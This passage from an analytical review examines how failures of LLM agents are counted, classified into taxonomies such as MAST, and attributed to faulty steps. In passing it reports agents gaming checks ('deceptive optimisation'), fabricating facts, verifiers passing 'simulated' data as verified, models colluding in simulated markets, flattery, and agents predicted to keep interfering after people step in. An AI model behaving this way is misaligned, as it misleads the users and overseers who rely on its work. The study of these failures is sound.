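| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Single type: passing a check without doing the task |

Mittal and colleagues excluded outages, so external tool failure, the most common type on GitHub, doesn't appear in their study. They also excluded cases in which the agent lacked an ability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. These exclusions make sense for studying how agents behave when people hand them a task, but they mean that the study can't show what share of all failures comes from behaviour.

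Users see what an agent did but usually not why, so these 23 types are mostly symptoms. An agent may keep running without progress because the model tends to repeat itself, the software has no stopping rule, or a service never responds. Forums for people who run models on their own machines had the most reports of agents running on like this, and Mittal and colleagues suggest that small, unstable set-ups may be responsible. Misrepresentation and problems with social behaviour, such as flattery, were more prominent in the forum for Claude users. The overall percentages therefore depend on which forums were chosen.

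The mix of failures also changed over the 18 months. Failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31.4% to 20.7% of the total, while problems with stopping and resources increased. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions, so people gave them longer tasks, where wasted time is more noticeable. This is plausible, although part of the increase may only reflect the smaller share of instruction and plan failures.

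To test the classifier, GPT-5.1, two people labelled 95 posts, agreeing with an average kappa of 0.71. Measured against the labels they agreed on, 95% of the failures the classifier reported were correct, but it found only 66% of those present. The 66% figure may be too high because the classifier had already flagged most of the 95 posts. Only 25 came from a random sample, so the test had little chance of including failures that the classifier missed completely.

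Mittal and colleagues then showed descriptions of the failures to 73 regular users of agents and asked whether they had ever encountered them. Between 14 and 17 people answered about each type. Thirteen of 16 had experienced excessive flattery or apology, which made up 1.3% of the failures on Reddit. Across all 23 types, the correlation between the ranking by frequency on Reddit and the ranking by share of respondents affected was 0.03, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 means no relation.

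The Reddit shares may still be useful. The survey asked whether something had ever happened, so a person whose agent flatters them every day counts the same as one who saw it once. Groups of 14 to 17 also give rough estimates, which weakens any correlation. But the result shows that people rarely post about some very common annoyances. Half of the participants couldn't describe a specific failure of this kind until they saw examples.

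Serious failures may also be missing because users don't notice them. Participants expected the failures they rated most serious to be the hardest to notice. Only one of 14 said that an agent had exposed their information, but someone whose agent leaked a customer list might never find out.

### Why no sample represents all deployed agents

Combining these sources wouldn't give a representative sample. External tool failures make up 20.5% of the records in Li and colleagues' full collection, but that collection has three times as many failures from GitHub as from papers. If the two sources were weighted equally, the figure would be about 14.5%. There is no correct weighting, because the share of all failures that each source captures is unknown.

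All of these sources also lack a count of successful runs, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents fail. About 2.7% of the Reddit posts described a failure, but that is a share of posts rather than runs.

The sources also cover some kinds of agents more than others. Most of the records come from open-source projects, programmers' questions and forums about coding agents, and Wu's assistant belongs to one technically skilled owner. Agents inside banks, hospitals and government offices are largely missing because their operators keep the records private. Many have good reasons, since a trace can contain customers' data and a list of failures can embarrass the company.

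Agents that keep working without making progress appear in Cemri and colleagues' recorded runs, in the Reddit complaints and in the comments from Shah and colleagues' developers. Because these sources miss different things, their agreement is good evidence that the problem is widespread, though not that it has the same cause each time. The percentages are similar, at 15.7% for repeated steps in the recorded runs and 15.4% for running on without progress on Reddit, but this is probably a coincidence because the two studies counted different things.

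Researchers would need a list of all deployed agents to draw a representative sample, and nobody has one. They would then have to pick runs at random, including runs that nobody complained about, and check the results independently.

A single company could do this for its own agent to learn how many failures its users don't report. Suppose it checks a random sample of runs and finds 10 crashes and 40 wrong answers, and users had reported eight of the crashes and two of the wrong answers. Users then report about 80% of crashes and 5% of wrong answers, so each reported crash represents about 1.25 crashes and each reported wrong answer about 20. The company could use these rates to correct its complaint counts, at least until it changed the model or its users changed their habits.

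## Whether the counts show a small number of clusters

These samples can't show how common each kind of failure is among all deployed agents, but each shows how its own failures are distributed. If a few classes accounted for most failures in very different samples, that would be decent evidence that agent failures cluster. Comparing the samples requires a common measure, because one study may sort failures into three categories and another into 65.

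### How many classes a count amounts to

The simplest measure is the share of failures in the top few classes. It is easy to understand, but it ignores how the remaining failures are spread. The effective number of classes takes every class into account. If $p_i$ is the share of failures in class $i$, then

$$\text{effective number of classes} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The sum of the squared class shares is the chance that two failures picked at random belong to the same class, and the effective number of classes is 1 divided by that sum. With four equally common classes, the sum is 0.25 and the effective number is 4. If one class has 70% of the failures and the other three have 10% each, the sum is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52 and the effective number is 1.9, so the failures are about as concentrated as if they were split equally between two classes.

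The shares of the 14 MAST modes in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* range from 15.7% for step repetition to 0.85% for information withholding. Squaring and adding all 14 gives

$$\frac{1}{0.157^2 + 0.132^2 + 0.124^2 + \dots + 0.0085^2} = \frac{1}{0.102} \approx 9.8$$

The top three modes account for 41.3% of the labels, and the labels are spread about as widely as if ten modes were equally common. For MAST's three categories, the equivalent number is 1 / (0.442² + 0.323² + 0.235²), or about 2.8. The slightly different split that *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* quotes also gives 2.8.

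The effective number is close to 3 because the 14 modes were divided into three categories, so it isn't evidence of three root causes. Three categories can't give more than 3, and many ways of dividing the modes into three groups will come close. For example, sorting the modes alphabetically and splitting them into groups of five, five and four puts 24%, 27% and 49% of the labels in the groups. That gives an effective number of 2.7, although alphabetical order has no bearing on why agents fail.

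Failures are more concentrated in the GitHub reports that Li and colleagues classified into 65 types. The top three types account for 570 of 1,196 failures, or 47.7%. Twelve types account for 841 failures, and the effective number of types is between about 8 and 9 regardless of how the other 355 failures are spread across the remaining types. Although this scheme has more than four times as many types as MAST, its effective number is slightly lower, mainly because external tool failures are so common. The concentration is specific to GitHub, as the same three types account for only 6.0% of the failures that Li and colleagues took from research papers.

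The best-looking result for a small number of causes comes from Wang and colleagues, who classified 95 failed runs by the kind of fault that started the trouble. They found 40 wrong decisions made with adequate information, 25 fabrications, 10 misread or dropped observations, 8 coordination faults, 7 interface faults, 4 defective task briefs and 1 fault in the environment. The effective number is

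$$\frac{95^2}{40^2 + 25^2 + 10^2 + 8^2 + 7^2 + 4^2 + 1^2} = \frac{9025}{2455} \approx 3.7$$

Wang and colleagues also classified the same runs in other ways, and each gives a different answer.

| How the 95 runs are classified | Classes available | Share of the top three | Effective number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Part of the system's state that the fault first corrupted | 6 | 97% | 1.7 |
| Kind of fault | 7 | 79% | 3.7 |
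| Phase of the work in which the fault entered | 8 | 75% | 4.3 |
| Phase and state together | 48 | 63% | 5.9 |
| Visible symptoms, using MAST's modes | 14 | about 50% | about 7.5 |

We can learn little about causes from the 1.7 in the first row, although it looks like very strong clustering. The number is low because 71 of the 95 faults first corrupted "task and knowledge state", a class that includes the agent's goals, plans, context, evidence and memory, and so covers most of what an agent works with.

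Relative to the number of available classes, the faults are no more concentrated than the symptoms. The effective number drops from 7.5 for symptoms to 3.7 for kinds of fault, as we would expect if a few faults produced many symptoms. But there are also twice as many symptom classes as kinds of fault, and in both cases the effective number is just over half the number of available classes.

The result also depends on where the boundaries between classes are. Splitting "wrong decision" into two equally common classes would raise the effective number from 3.7 to 5.5. Merging wrong decisions with fabrications instead would lower it to 2.0. Either change would be defensible. Wang and colleagues say the kind of fault was the hardest thing to label, and they expect a human check to change some labels.

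The effective number is still useful for comparing two versions of an agent under the same list of classes, although it doesn't measure how many causes there are. A fall from 9 to 4 would mean that fewer kinds of failure dominate, but a developer would also need to know whether the total number of failures had fallen.

### Classes that nobody has seen yet

A count can also look concentrated because the sample is too small to include the rarer classes. Researchers who build a taxonomy by reading failures therefore look for saturation, the point at which new failures stop adding classes. MAST's creators kept reading traces until they found no new failure modes, but they don't claim that MAST covers every possible failure.

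Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured saturation on a much larger collection. They studied debates in which several models answer a question separately, see one another's answers and revise their own for up to five rounds. The questions covered subjects such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming. Of 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those lasted more than one round.

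Pitre and colleagues chose six broad classes of failure in advance, including failures to correct a mistake and failures in how the group reached agreement. They then used language models to generate finer labels from the traces, with some manual clean-up. To see how quickly the labels appeared, they drew random samples of different sizes, with ten at each size below the full collection.

| Failed traces in the sample | Share of the 26 fine labels found | Average number of labels found |
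|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 80.8% | 21.0 |
| 200 | 91.9% | 23.9 |
| 500 | 95.4% | 24.8 |
| 2,000 | 99.2% | 25.8 |
| 3,211 | 100% | 26 |

Samples of 50 traces were enough to find all six broad classes, but this was almost guaranteed. The least common class, poor communication, occurs in 456 of the 3,211 traces, so a random sample of 50 would miss it only about once in 2,000 tries. Classes this broad will appear quickly whether or not they correspond to real causes, so the result gives little support to Pitre and colleagues' conclusion that the broad structure of these failures is relatively stable.

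The fine labels take longer because some are very rare. Only 14 traces contain a tool result that an agent misread, and a sample of 50 has about an 80% chance of including none of them. A developer who read 50 traces could reasonably conclude that agents never misread tool results, although it would happen every day in a service that ran thousands of debates a day.

The 100% in the last row is guaranteed, because the labels came from these same traces. In a fairer test, annotators read 200 of the failed traces without seeing the taxonomy and described the errors in their own words. Of those errors, 93.4% fitted one of the fine labels. The other 6.6% fitted none, even though the language models had drawn on these traces when they proposed the labels.

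The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives a rough idea of what a sample has missed. If $n$ is the number of failures and $f_1$ is the number of classes that contain exactly one of them, then

$$\text{chance that the next failure belongs to an unseen class} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

To see why, we can remove one failure from the sample. Its class disappears only if that failure was the only member. Repeating this for every failure shows how often a failure would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

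Wang and colleagues classify 95 faults by eight phases and six kinds of state, which form a grid of 48 cells. The faults occupy 15 cells, and five of those contain a single fault. Dividing these five faults by the total of 95 gives an estimate that 5.3% of new failures, or about one in 19, will land in a cell that is still empty. The estimate doesn't show how many of the 33 empty cells will eventually fill.

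This holds only for more runs of the same sort. No people took part in the runs, so none of the 95 faults began in human approvals or company policies. An agent that needs a manager's approval for purchases might regularly have such faults, but this sample could not show that. The method also fails when labellers have to use a closed list. They had to assign every fault in the sample to one of seven kinds, so an eighth could never appear.

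### Failures that are not independent

The Good–Turing estimate and any margin of error that assumes independent records both treat each failure as a separate draw from the same population. Agent failures often aren't independent, so one fault can look like a cluster.

A single run can produce many labels, as in *MAD*, the public collection of traces behind MAST. Pitre and colleagues' 3,211 traces have about 15,100 labels, nearly five per trace, and some of these tend to follow one another. Compared with agents at the same point in other debates, agents that had agreed too early were 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result and 1.6 times as likely to ignore a correction. Pitre and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove that early agreement causes the later errors. If it does, a count will include several failures that came from the same fault.

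Their largest experimental effect shows that the fix for a failure can be very different from what its label suggests. Failures to correct a mistake occurred in 94.9% of the failed traces and flawed agreement in 83.4%, and both labels describe problems in how the agents debate. Letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining facts from several sources, and made premature agreement less common. Adding agents, assigning them roles or putting one in charge had no clear effect on how often they agreed too early.

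This was hard to see from the labels. Errors in using tools and evidence appeared in 38% of failed debates and 39% of successful ones, so they seemed almost unrelated to failure. The agents probably agreed on wrong answers partly because they lacked the facts to reject them, but an annotator who labels the agreement would not record that as the cause. This result is some of the best evidence so far that one repair can prevent failures with different symptoms, although it isn't surprising that documents help with factual questions.

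Records can also share a source. Li and colleagues' 1,196 GitHub failures came from 467 bug reports and proposed code changes, 301 of which supplied more than one failure. If all the failures in each one had the same cause, there would be only 467 independent cases. To check whether this mattered, the researchers recalculated their margin of error by resampling whole projects and papers instead of individual failures. The 95% interval for the difference in execution failures between GitHub and research papers changed only from 39.4–53.2 percentage points to 39.1–53.6. Shared sources therefore hardly affect that result, though one unreliable service could still inflate the count for a particular type of failure.

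The problem can be much worse when agents work together, because a fault in one can spread to the others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* describes an agent that could fetch web pages with a script but reported that it had no web access, because its built-in browser was switched off. Other agents accept such reports. In more than 2,500 runs, the researchers found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. The whole team can therefore come to believe a false report, and no agent tries the task again.

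Suppose 40 agents in one team fail because they repeat the same false claim, and 60 unrelated failures are spread evenly over 12 other classes. Counting all 100 failures gives an effective number of classes of 5.3. Counting the false claim once gives 12.4, so the repeats of that one event make the failures look more than twice as concentrated as they are.

A false claim that spreads between agents and causes 40 failures can be counted once or 40 times, depending on the purpose. An estimate of harm should include all 40, since each may have affected a different customer. Someone looking for causes should count the false claim once and record its spread as a separate fault. If the agents had checked one another's claims, they might have prevented 39 of the 40 failures, whatever the original mistake was.

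Runs that never interact can also be dependent if they use the same model. In simulated markets where the prompts raised the possibility of collusion, some buyer models colluded in almost every market and others consistently refused. Running another hundred markets with one of the colluding models would add many failures to the count but reveal very little about agents built on other models.

### Whether different taxonomies find the same classes

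If agent failures fall into a few natural classes, researchers working separately should arrive at similar lists. Li and colleagues tested this by matching their failure types to MAST's 14 modes, and found at least one match for every mode. But 63% of their failures from GitHub and 67% of those from papers belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. Much of this difference is due to scope, since MAST concerns how agents work together and has no modes for outages or badly formatted input.

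The 63% also depends on how one decides what counts as a counterpart. Li and colleagues directly assessed 50 randomly chosen GitHub failures and judged that MAST had no suitable mode for 39 of them, whereas matching by type gave 33. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50 (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.32), which is too weak an agreement for the exact percentage to mean much.

Li and colleagues' hold-out test looks far more encouraging. They fixed their list of failure types, then searched for new research papers published between July 2025 and late September 2026. Twelve papers qualified, containing 69 failures, and 68 of these fitted an existing type. The exception was a case of "context collapse".

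This test measures the unseen share directly, at 1 in 69 records, or 1.4%. With so few records, the true share could be as high as about 8% even if the records were independent, and it could be higher because several came from each paper. The test covered only failures from papers, so it doesn't show how well the types would fit new GitHub failures. The list also includes general labels for failures with a clear source but an unclear mechanism, which makes it easy for a failure to fit.

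*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, from October 2026, is a harder test for the older taxonomies because its agents work for different people or organisations whose interests may conflict, as when a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's. Each agent also keeps private information. From runs in 488 scenarios, the researchers derived 20 failure modes in four groups: finding and using other agents, keeping an accurate shared understanding, checking claims, and acting faithfully for the person the agent represents.

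Some of these failures could hardly occur in the systems behind MAST, such as a buyer's agent telling the seller its spending limit, or two parties filing different versions of the same agreement. The MAST study reached saturation only for agents that shared a goal and a workspace. A new way of deploying agents can therefore add classes of failure even after years of careful reading.

The two lists may overlap more than their names suggest. The new list has no class for step repetition, but the researchers deliberately left out general model flaws, so an agent could have repeated itself without anyone recording it. They also describe agents that keep asking others for something they have been told is unavailable, sometimes until the whole team is stuck in a loop. They class this as a failure to use the replies, but an annotator using MAST's list might well call it step repetition.

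Poor checking appears in both taxonomies. Because the systems and taxonomies differ so much, this is better evidence of a recurring problem than a matching number of categories. Poor checking may still have several causes. Of the 44 runs in which Wang and colleagues found MAST's "incorrect verification", 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, six with a coordination fault, four with a misread observation and two with a defective brief. In some runs, the checker needed to find the source of a claimed fact, and in others to notice that the team was working on the wrong task.

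### Whether there is a true taxonomy to find

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped create MAST, conclude in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* that researchers should stop looking for one list of failures that fits every agent. Their new method, AdaMAST, uses language models to read an agent system's traces and write a list of failure codes for that system alone. They say it "induces" a taxonomy rather than "infers" one, because "infer" would suggest a hidden true taxonomy, and they think none exists.

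Cemri and colleagues' main evidence is that the lists have little in common. They measured overlap as the number of codes two lists share divided by the number that appear in either, and the average across six kinds of task was 0.14. For example, a programming agent might choose a quick strategy that can't solve the problem, while an agent answering science questions might produce a neat calculation that breaks a physical law. They argue that if one fixed checklist were enough, AdaMAST would keep producing it.

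But the method makes low overlap very likely. It sorts codes into system-level failures, failures of particular roles and failures specific to the subject, so every list is meant to contain codes that other subjects lack. The list for one set of mathematics questions has four system-level codes and nine subject codes, and the list for a reading test has four and ten. Even if all four system-level codes were identical, two lists with different subject codes would share only 4 of 23 distinct codes, an overlap of 0.17.

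When the researchers compared the lists only on a fixed set of general failures, such as looping or running out of context, the average overlap rose to 0.50. Lists drawn from a short fixed set can overlap this much by chance. If each kind of task had a random two thirds of the general failures, the expected overlap would also be about 0.5. Neither this figure nor the lower one shows whether the failures have common causes.

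A fixed list of failure modes also does nearly as well as a tailored one in some practical tests, though the tailored list may be slightly better. In one experiment, an agent called SWE-agent tried to fix 50 software bugs. It fixed 25 without reviewing its work along the way, 30 when it reviewed its work without a list, 34 with MAST's fixed list and 35 with AdaMAST's tailored one. In a similar test of 150 attempts, Claude Code succeeded 96 times without a list, 101 times with MAST's and 106 times with AdaMAST's.

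The best reply to Cemri and colleagues is that failures can share causes even if there is no single correct way to classify them. Doctors can classify infections by organ or by microbe, and an antibiotic that kills the microbe works under either system. Similarly, "edge-case omission" in a mathematics agent and "plan skips verification" in a coding agent are different codes, but both might become rarer if the model learned to test its work before submitting it. Whether they would depends on the agents, so comparing lists of codes can't settle it.

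Cemri and colleagues come close to this view. They keep their three broad groups fixed because each points to a different repair: changing the software around the agents, changing a role, or supplying knowledge of the subject. They don't treat these groups as the only correct ones. In two tests, the grouped list did 3.3 and 1.7 percentage points better than the same kind of list without groups, but neither difference was conclusive.

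Their position is stronger when whether a behaviour counts as a failure depends on the situation. Withholding information is correct for an agent negotiating on a buyer's behalf but a failure for one that is supposed to report a security breach. No list based on behaviour alone can classify both cases correctly. A usable taxonomy also has to leave out some distinctions, and a developer who can retrain the model will need different distinctions from one who can only edit its instructions.

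They are therefore probably right that there is no single vocabulary to find, but this doesn't show that agents have many unrelated causes of failure. Their own data are somewhat concentrated: in each of the five runs they examined, the most common 20% or so of the codes accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of all the times a code applied. But the codes are only loosely tied to failure. In a test on tasks that an agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed, failed attempts had a median of four codes and successful ones had a median of three. Most of the problems on such a list can also occur in a successful run, so finding the cause of a failure means working out which of them, if any, made that particular run fail.

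## Tracing a failed run back to where it went wrong

Failure attribution means deciding which step, agent or component made a run fail. Usually a person or a language model reads the trace of a failed run and tries to name the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Suppose the expense agent misreads a hotel bill at step 4, submits the wrong amount at step 9 and learns at step 12 that the accounts department has rejected the claim. Step 4 is the one to name, because a correct reading there would have prevented the rejection.

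### Who&When and its decisive errors

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced this task together with a test set called Who&When. The set contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents trying to answer questions that require web searches and other tools. Of these, 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system whose orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. The other 126 came from CaptainAgent, in which a manager agent assembles a new group of "experts" for each question. Magentic-One's runs have a median of about 33 steps, compared with 10 for CaptainAgent's.

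A step in a failed run contains a decisive error if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step. This assumes that everything before the step stays the same and the system continues from the corrected action. The goal is to find the earliest such step. Three experts labelled the runs by hand, so each label is a judgment about what would have happened.

Early results were poor. Zhang and colleagues reported 53.5% accuracy in naming the responsible agent and 14.2% in naming the step where the run went wrong. The agent is easier to identify because a team has only a few, but knowing it helps less. An orchestrator may act 20 times in one run, so a developer who knows only that the orchestrator was at fault still has most of the trace to read.

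### Checking each step against rules

Better evidence can help a model find the step where a run went wrong. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes rules for a run and checks which steps break them. Some rules come from the definitions of the agent's tools and from the company's policy, if there is one. Others come from the task and what has already happened in the run. Each rule has a condition that determines when it applies. Ordinary code checks the simple rules, such as whether a tool call includes every required argument, and a language model checks those that need interpretation. The system records each violation with its evidence. A model then reads the trace and this record, identifies the first failure from which the run did not recover, and assigns it to one of nine categories.

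For example, a shop's agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a rule that this number must match the tool's reply, then counted the options in the reply and got a different number.

Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx on 170 failed runs that people had labelled. The table shows how often it identified the step where the run went wrong, compared with the same model reading the trace without AgentRx.

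| Source of the runs | Median steps | Model alone | Best version of AgentRx |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed runs from two older collections | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

AgentRx's headline result is a 75% average relative improvement over earlier work, measured against an adapted version of Who&When's method. Over the same model alone, the gain is 2 to 13 percentage points, and not all of it comes from the rules. On the cloud incidents, the best version used only a checklist of questions about the categories, and adding the rule violations brought accuracy back down to 80.2%. The table shows the best version for each group, chosen after the fact, so someone using AgentRx on new runs should probably expect slightly smaller gains.

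Some of AgentRx's mistakes show why broken rules are an imperfect guide to causes. In one cloud incident, a query failed because the service's endpoint had a problem, but most of the recorded violations concerned the agent's choice of query and target, which pointed to the wrong type of failure. In a Magentic-One run, the orchestrator planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the run much later, at step 51, but the block was a symptom of the earlier error.

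### Which step counts as the decisive one

AgentRx and Who&When are meant to identify slightly different steps. Barke and colleagues describe a run in which the mistake marked in Who&When was one the orchestrator recovered from by giving the job to a different agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when the orchestrator made up a file path.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a third definition, the point at which failure becomes inevitable given what each agent was supposed to do. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 5, and a verifier meant to catch such inventions accepts it at step 7. The verifier could still have saved the run, so under this definition the error is the verifier's, at step 7. Under Who&When's definition it is at step 5, because correcting that step would also have prevented the failure, and it came earlier.

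The choice of definition changes which cause gets counted. Under the first definition, the cause is a failed check, which a developer might fix by giving the verifier a way to look up sources. Under the second, it is a fabrication, which may require retraining the model. Two careful teams could agree on everything that happened in the trace and still report different leading causes. Adding verifiers to a system would also tend to increase its count of verification failures under the first definition, even if those verifiers caught some mistakes.

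Some failed runs never reach a point where success becomes impossible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed runs of a customer-service agent that used a small, old model, Llama 3.1 8B. They searched each run for the first change to the database that made the customer's goal unreachable and found one in only 66 runs (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible. The share of failed runs with such a change varied from 2.3% on retail tasks to 36.4% on airline tasks, and it reached 87.4% for a GPT-4.1 agent on a telecoms test.

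When a failed run has no verified decisive step, Naagarajan and Streif label the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. A rule that always picks the last step, without examining the run, is therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on three of their sets of runs and beats every method they tested on those sets. On failures with a verified decisive step, the same rule does little better than chance.

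An agent may give up because it misread a policy ten steps earlier and concluded that it wasn't allowed to help. Searching for an irreversible action will miss that misreading, and labelling the last step will record only that the agent stopped.

### How accurate attribution is now

Accuracy has risen a lot since Who&When appeared, but the better methods still miss about half of the decisive steps. The table shows step accuracy on the two parts of Who&When.

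| Method | CaptainAgent runs | Magentic-One runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, judging one step at a time | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| FAMAS | 23.8% | 41.4% |

The first two rows come from *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). ReCast feeds the trace to a language model and learns which patterns in the model's internal activity mark the decisive step. The other two come from *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its filter, DuoTrace, learns what successful runs look like, selects the most unusual fifth of the steps in a failed run, and passes them with their immediate context to a method such as CORRECT, which prompts a language model to identify the step and agent at fault. Together, DuoTrace and CORRECT find the right step in 50.0% of all runs and the right agent in 72.3%.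 FAMAS replays runs and ranks actions statistically.

No method leads on both parts. The differences on the Magentic-One runs are also small in absolute terms, since there are only 58 runs and each counts for 1.7 percentage points. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) still describes models as performing poorly when simply asked to identify the step where a run went wrong.

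Methods find the faulty step far more often when researchers planted the error. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting a failure. ReCast finds the right step in 91.4% of its test runs after training on others from the same benchmark, and GPT-5.6 Luna reaches 63.6% without that training. Accuracy is higher than on natural failures partly because there are fewer steps to choose from. A random guess is right 25.7% of the time on this benchmark but only about 6% on the Magentic-One runs. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, although the best unaided judge in Bi and colleagues' experiment found only 18% of the errors planted there.

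Who&When may also understate how well a developer could trace a failure, because it records what agents wrote but not the inputs they received. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs with complete inputs, system details and working copies of the software. A model named the right step 17% of the time when it saw only the outputs, 30% when it could browse the full records, and 33% when it could also rerun parts of the system. Chen and colleagues also judge that in at least 21% of Who&When's cases, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from the outputs alone, so a method could only score 100% on those cases by matching the experts' guesses.

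### Where faults entered in 95 failed runs

In work from November 2026, Wang and colleagues, whose counts of fault types appeared earlier, asked where the fault entered a failed run, how it led to the final failure, and whether anything in the trace contradicted it along the way. They studied 95 failed runs, 88 from Who&When and seven from MAD.

A separate instance of the model Claude annotated each run by reading its trace from start to finish and filling in 38 fields according to a written protocol. It had to find the earliest fault whose consequences led to the failure and cite the step where that fault appeared. It could also record a second, independent fault. No people applied the protocol to the same runs, so there is no measure of human agreement. Claude rated its own confidence as high for 38 runs, medium for 55 and low for two.

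In the Who&When runs, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came a median of 67% of the run later. In a ten-step run, that would put the fault at about step 2 and the failure at step 8 or 9. The 18% figure partly reflects the protocol, since looking for the earliest fault tends to turn up early ones. But the long gap is still a good reason to examine more than the end of the trace.

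Claude didn't see the existing Who&When labels, so they provide a partial check on its choices. It chose the same step as the human experts in 40 of the 88 runs and came within one step in 52. On the short CaptainAgent runs, it was within one step 66% of the time, while two steps picked at random from a nine-step run would be that close about 31% of the time. On the long runs, it was within one step 45% of the time, far more often than expected by chance.

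Claude marked an earlier step than the experts did in 37 runs. Usually a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and the agent was merely acting on it at the step the experts had marked. In the 11 runs where Claude marked a later step, the agents had usually repaired the error the experts marked, and a different one caused the failure. These disagreements are reasonable, but a developer would respond differently depending on which label was right.

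In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence before the failure that contradicted the mistaken belief or action. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 41, an agent had it in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on anyway. One verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified.

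Agents overlooked or dismissed contrary evidence in 60 of the 95 runs, but this may not be the common root cause of the failures. The annotator knew how each run ended, and contrary evidence is much easier to recognise when one already knows what was wrong. The sample also contains no successful runs. If agents ignore contrary evidence about as often in those, it can't explain much about why the others failed. Applying the protocol to successful runs, with the endings hidden in both groups, would test this with little extra work.

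An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and there was some response in 34, but no response fully removed the wrong information. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had led them into a loop, so the loop came back in another form.

Failures started differently in the two main systems. Fabrications started 39% of the CaptainAgent failures but only 7% of the Magentic-One failures. 20% of the CaptainAgent runs went wrong at the beginning, mostly because the manager passed on a garbled or substituted version of the question. None of the Magentic-One runs failed that way.

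Knowing the symptom did little to narrow down the origin. Each of the ten common MAST modes, including incorrect verification with its five kinds of origin, traced back to between four and 11 of Wang and colleagues' combinations of phase and state. One combination, a bad plan or choice about the task, was among the three most frequent origins for all ten modes. This partly supports the idea that a few causes produce many symptoms, but that combination is defined so broadly that we would expect it to be common.

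### The objection that there is no single root cause

Some accident researchers, among them Richard Cook, Nancy Leveson and Sidney Dekker, reject the search for a single root cause. They argue that a system with several safeguards usually fails only when several things go wrong together. Investigators can always look for an earlier cause, so the "root" is wherever they stop, which is often at something they know how to fix.

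Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts an incident at a company that lets agents repair its software without asking anyone. The agents encounter a fault they can't handle, make it worse by trying to fix it, and may keep interfering after people step in. The original fault, the bad repairs and the permission to act alone would all have contributed, so the choice of one as the root cause would depend more on the investigator than on the incident.

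The objection is a problem for Who&When's definition of a decisive error. If a failure needed two faults, correcting either one would have prevented it. The definition then selects the earlier fault, but coming first doesn't make it more of a cause. If each fault was enough by itself to cause the failure, the run still fails when only one is corrected, so no step meets the definition.

This may be fairly common, since Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault in 34 of 95 runs. They don't say how often that fault would have been enough by itself to make the run fail. In TRAIL, another collection of annotated traces, Naagarajan and Streif count more than one error in 81.1% of 143 traces, with an average of about four, but many of those errors may have been harmless.

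Experts also disagree about which steps are at fault. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Tanjim and colleagues hired three specialists to read 289 failed runs for a benchmark called MP-Bench. Working separately, the specialists marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three specialists marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and just one marked 56.1%. These shares imply that when one specialist marked a step, the chance that a given colleague had also marked it was, on average, slightly less than even. The paper reports disagreement between specialists of up to about 60%.

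Many of these disagreements are about what a good run would have looked like, so more careful reading won't settle them. One specialist might expect the agents to search the web first and mark the step where they started writing code as the mistake, while another considers code a good way to begin.

But MP-Bench probably overstates how much specialists disagree about which single step was decisive. They could mark as many steps as they liked, so a strict specialist and a lenient one would differ on dozens of minor steps even if they agreed on the worst mistake. When Chen and colleagues asked experts for one step per run, first-round agreement was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the responsible agent. These scores use Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Experts agreed on the step much more than they would by chance, but still fell about a third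 short of perfect agreement on this scale.

According to In and colleagues, models looked bad at attribution mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. They asked each model three times where a run went wrong and ranked the steps by how often the model named them. They scored these rankings from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the steps that most specialists marked were near the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long runs and 0.79 on the short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. This is good evidence that models notice many of the same problems as people. It doesn't show that the benchmarks explain all of the models' earlier poor results, because models also miss planted faults, where the correct answer isn't a matter of opinion.

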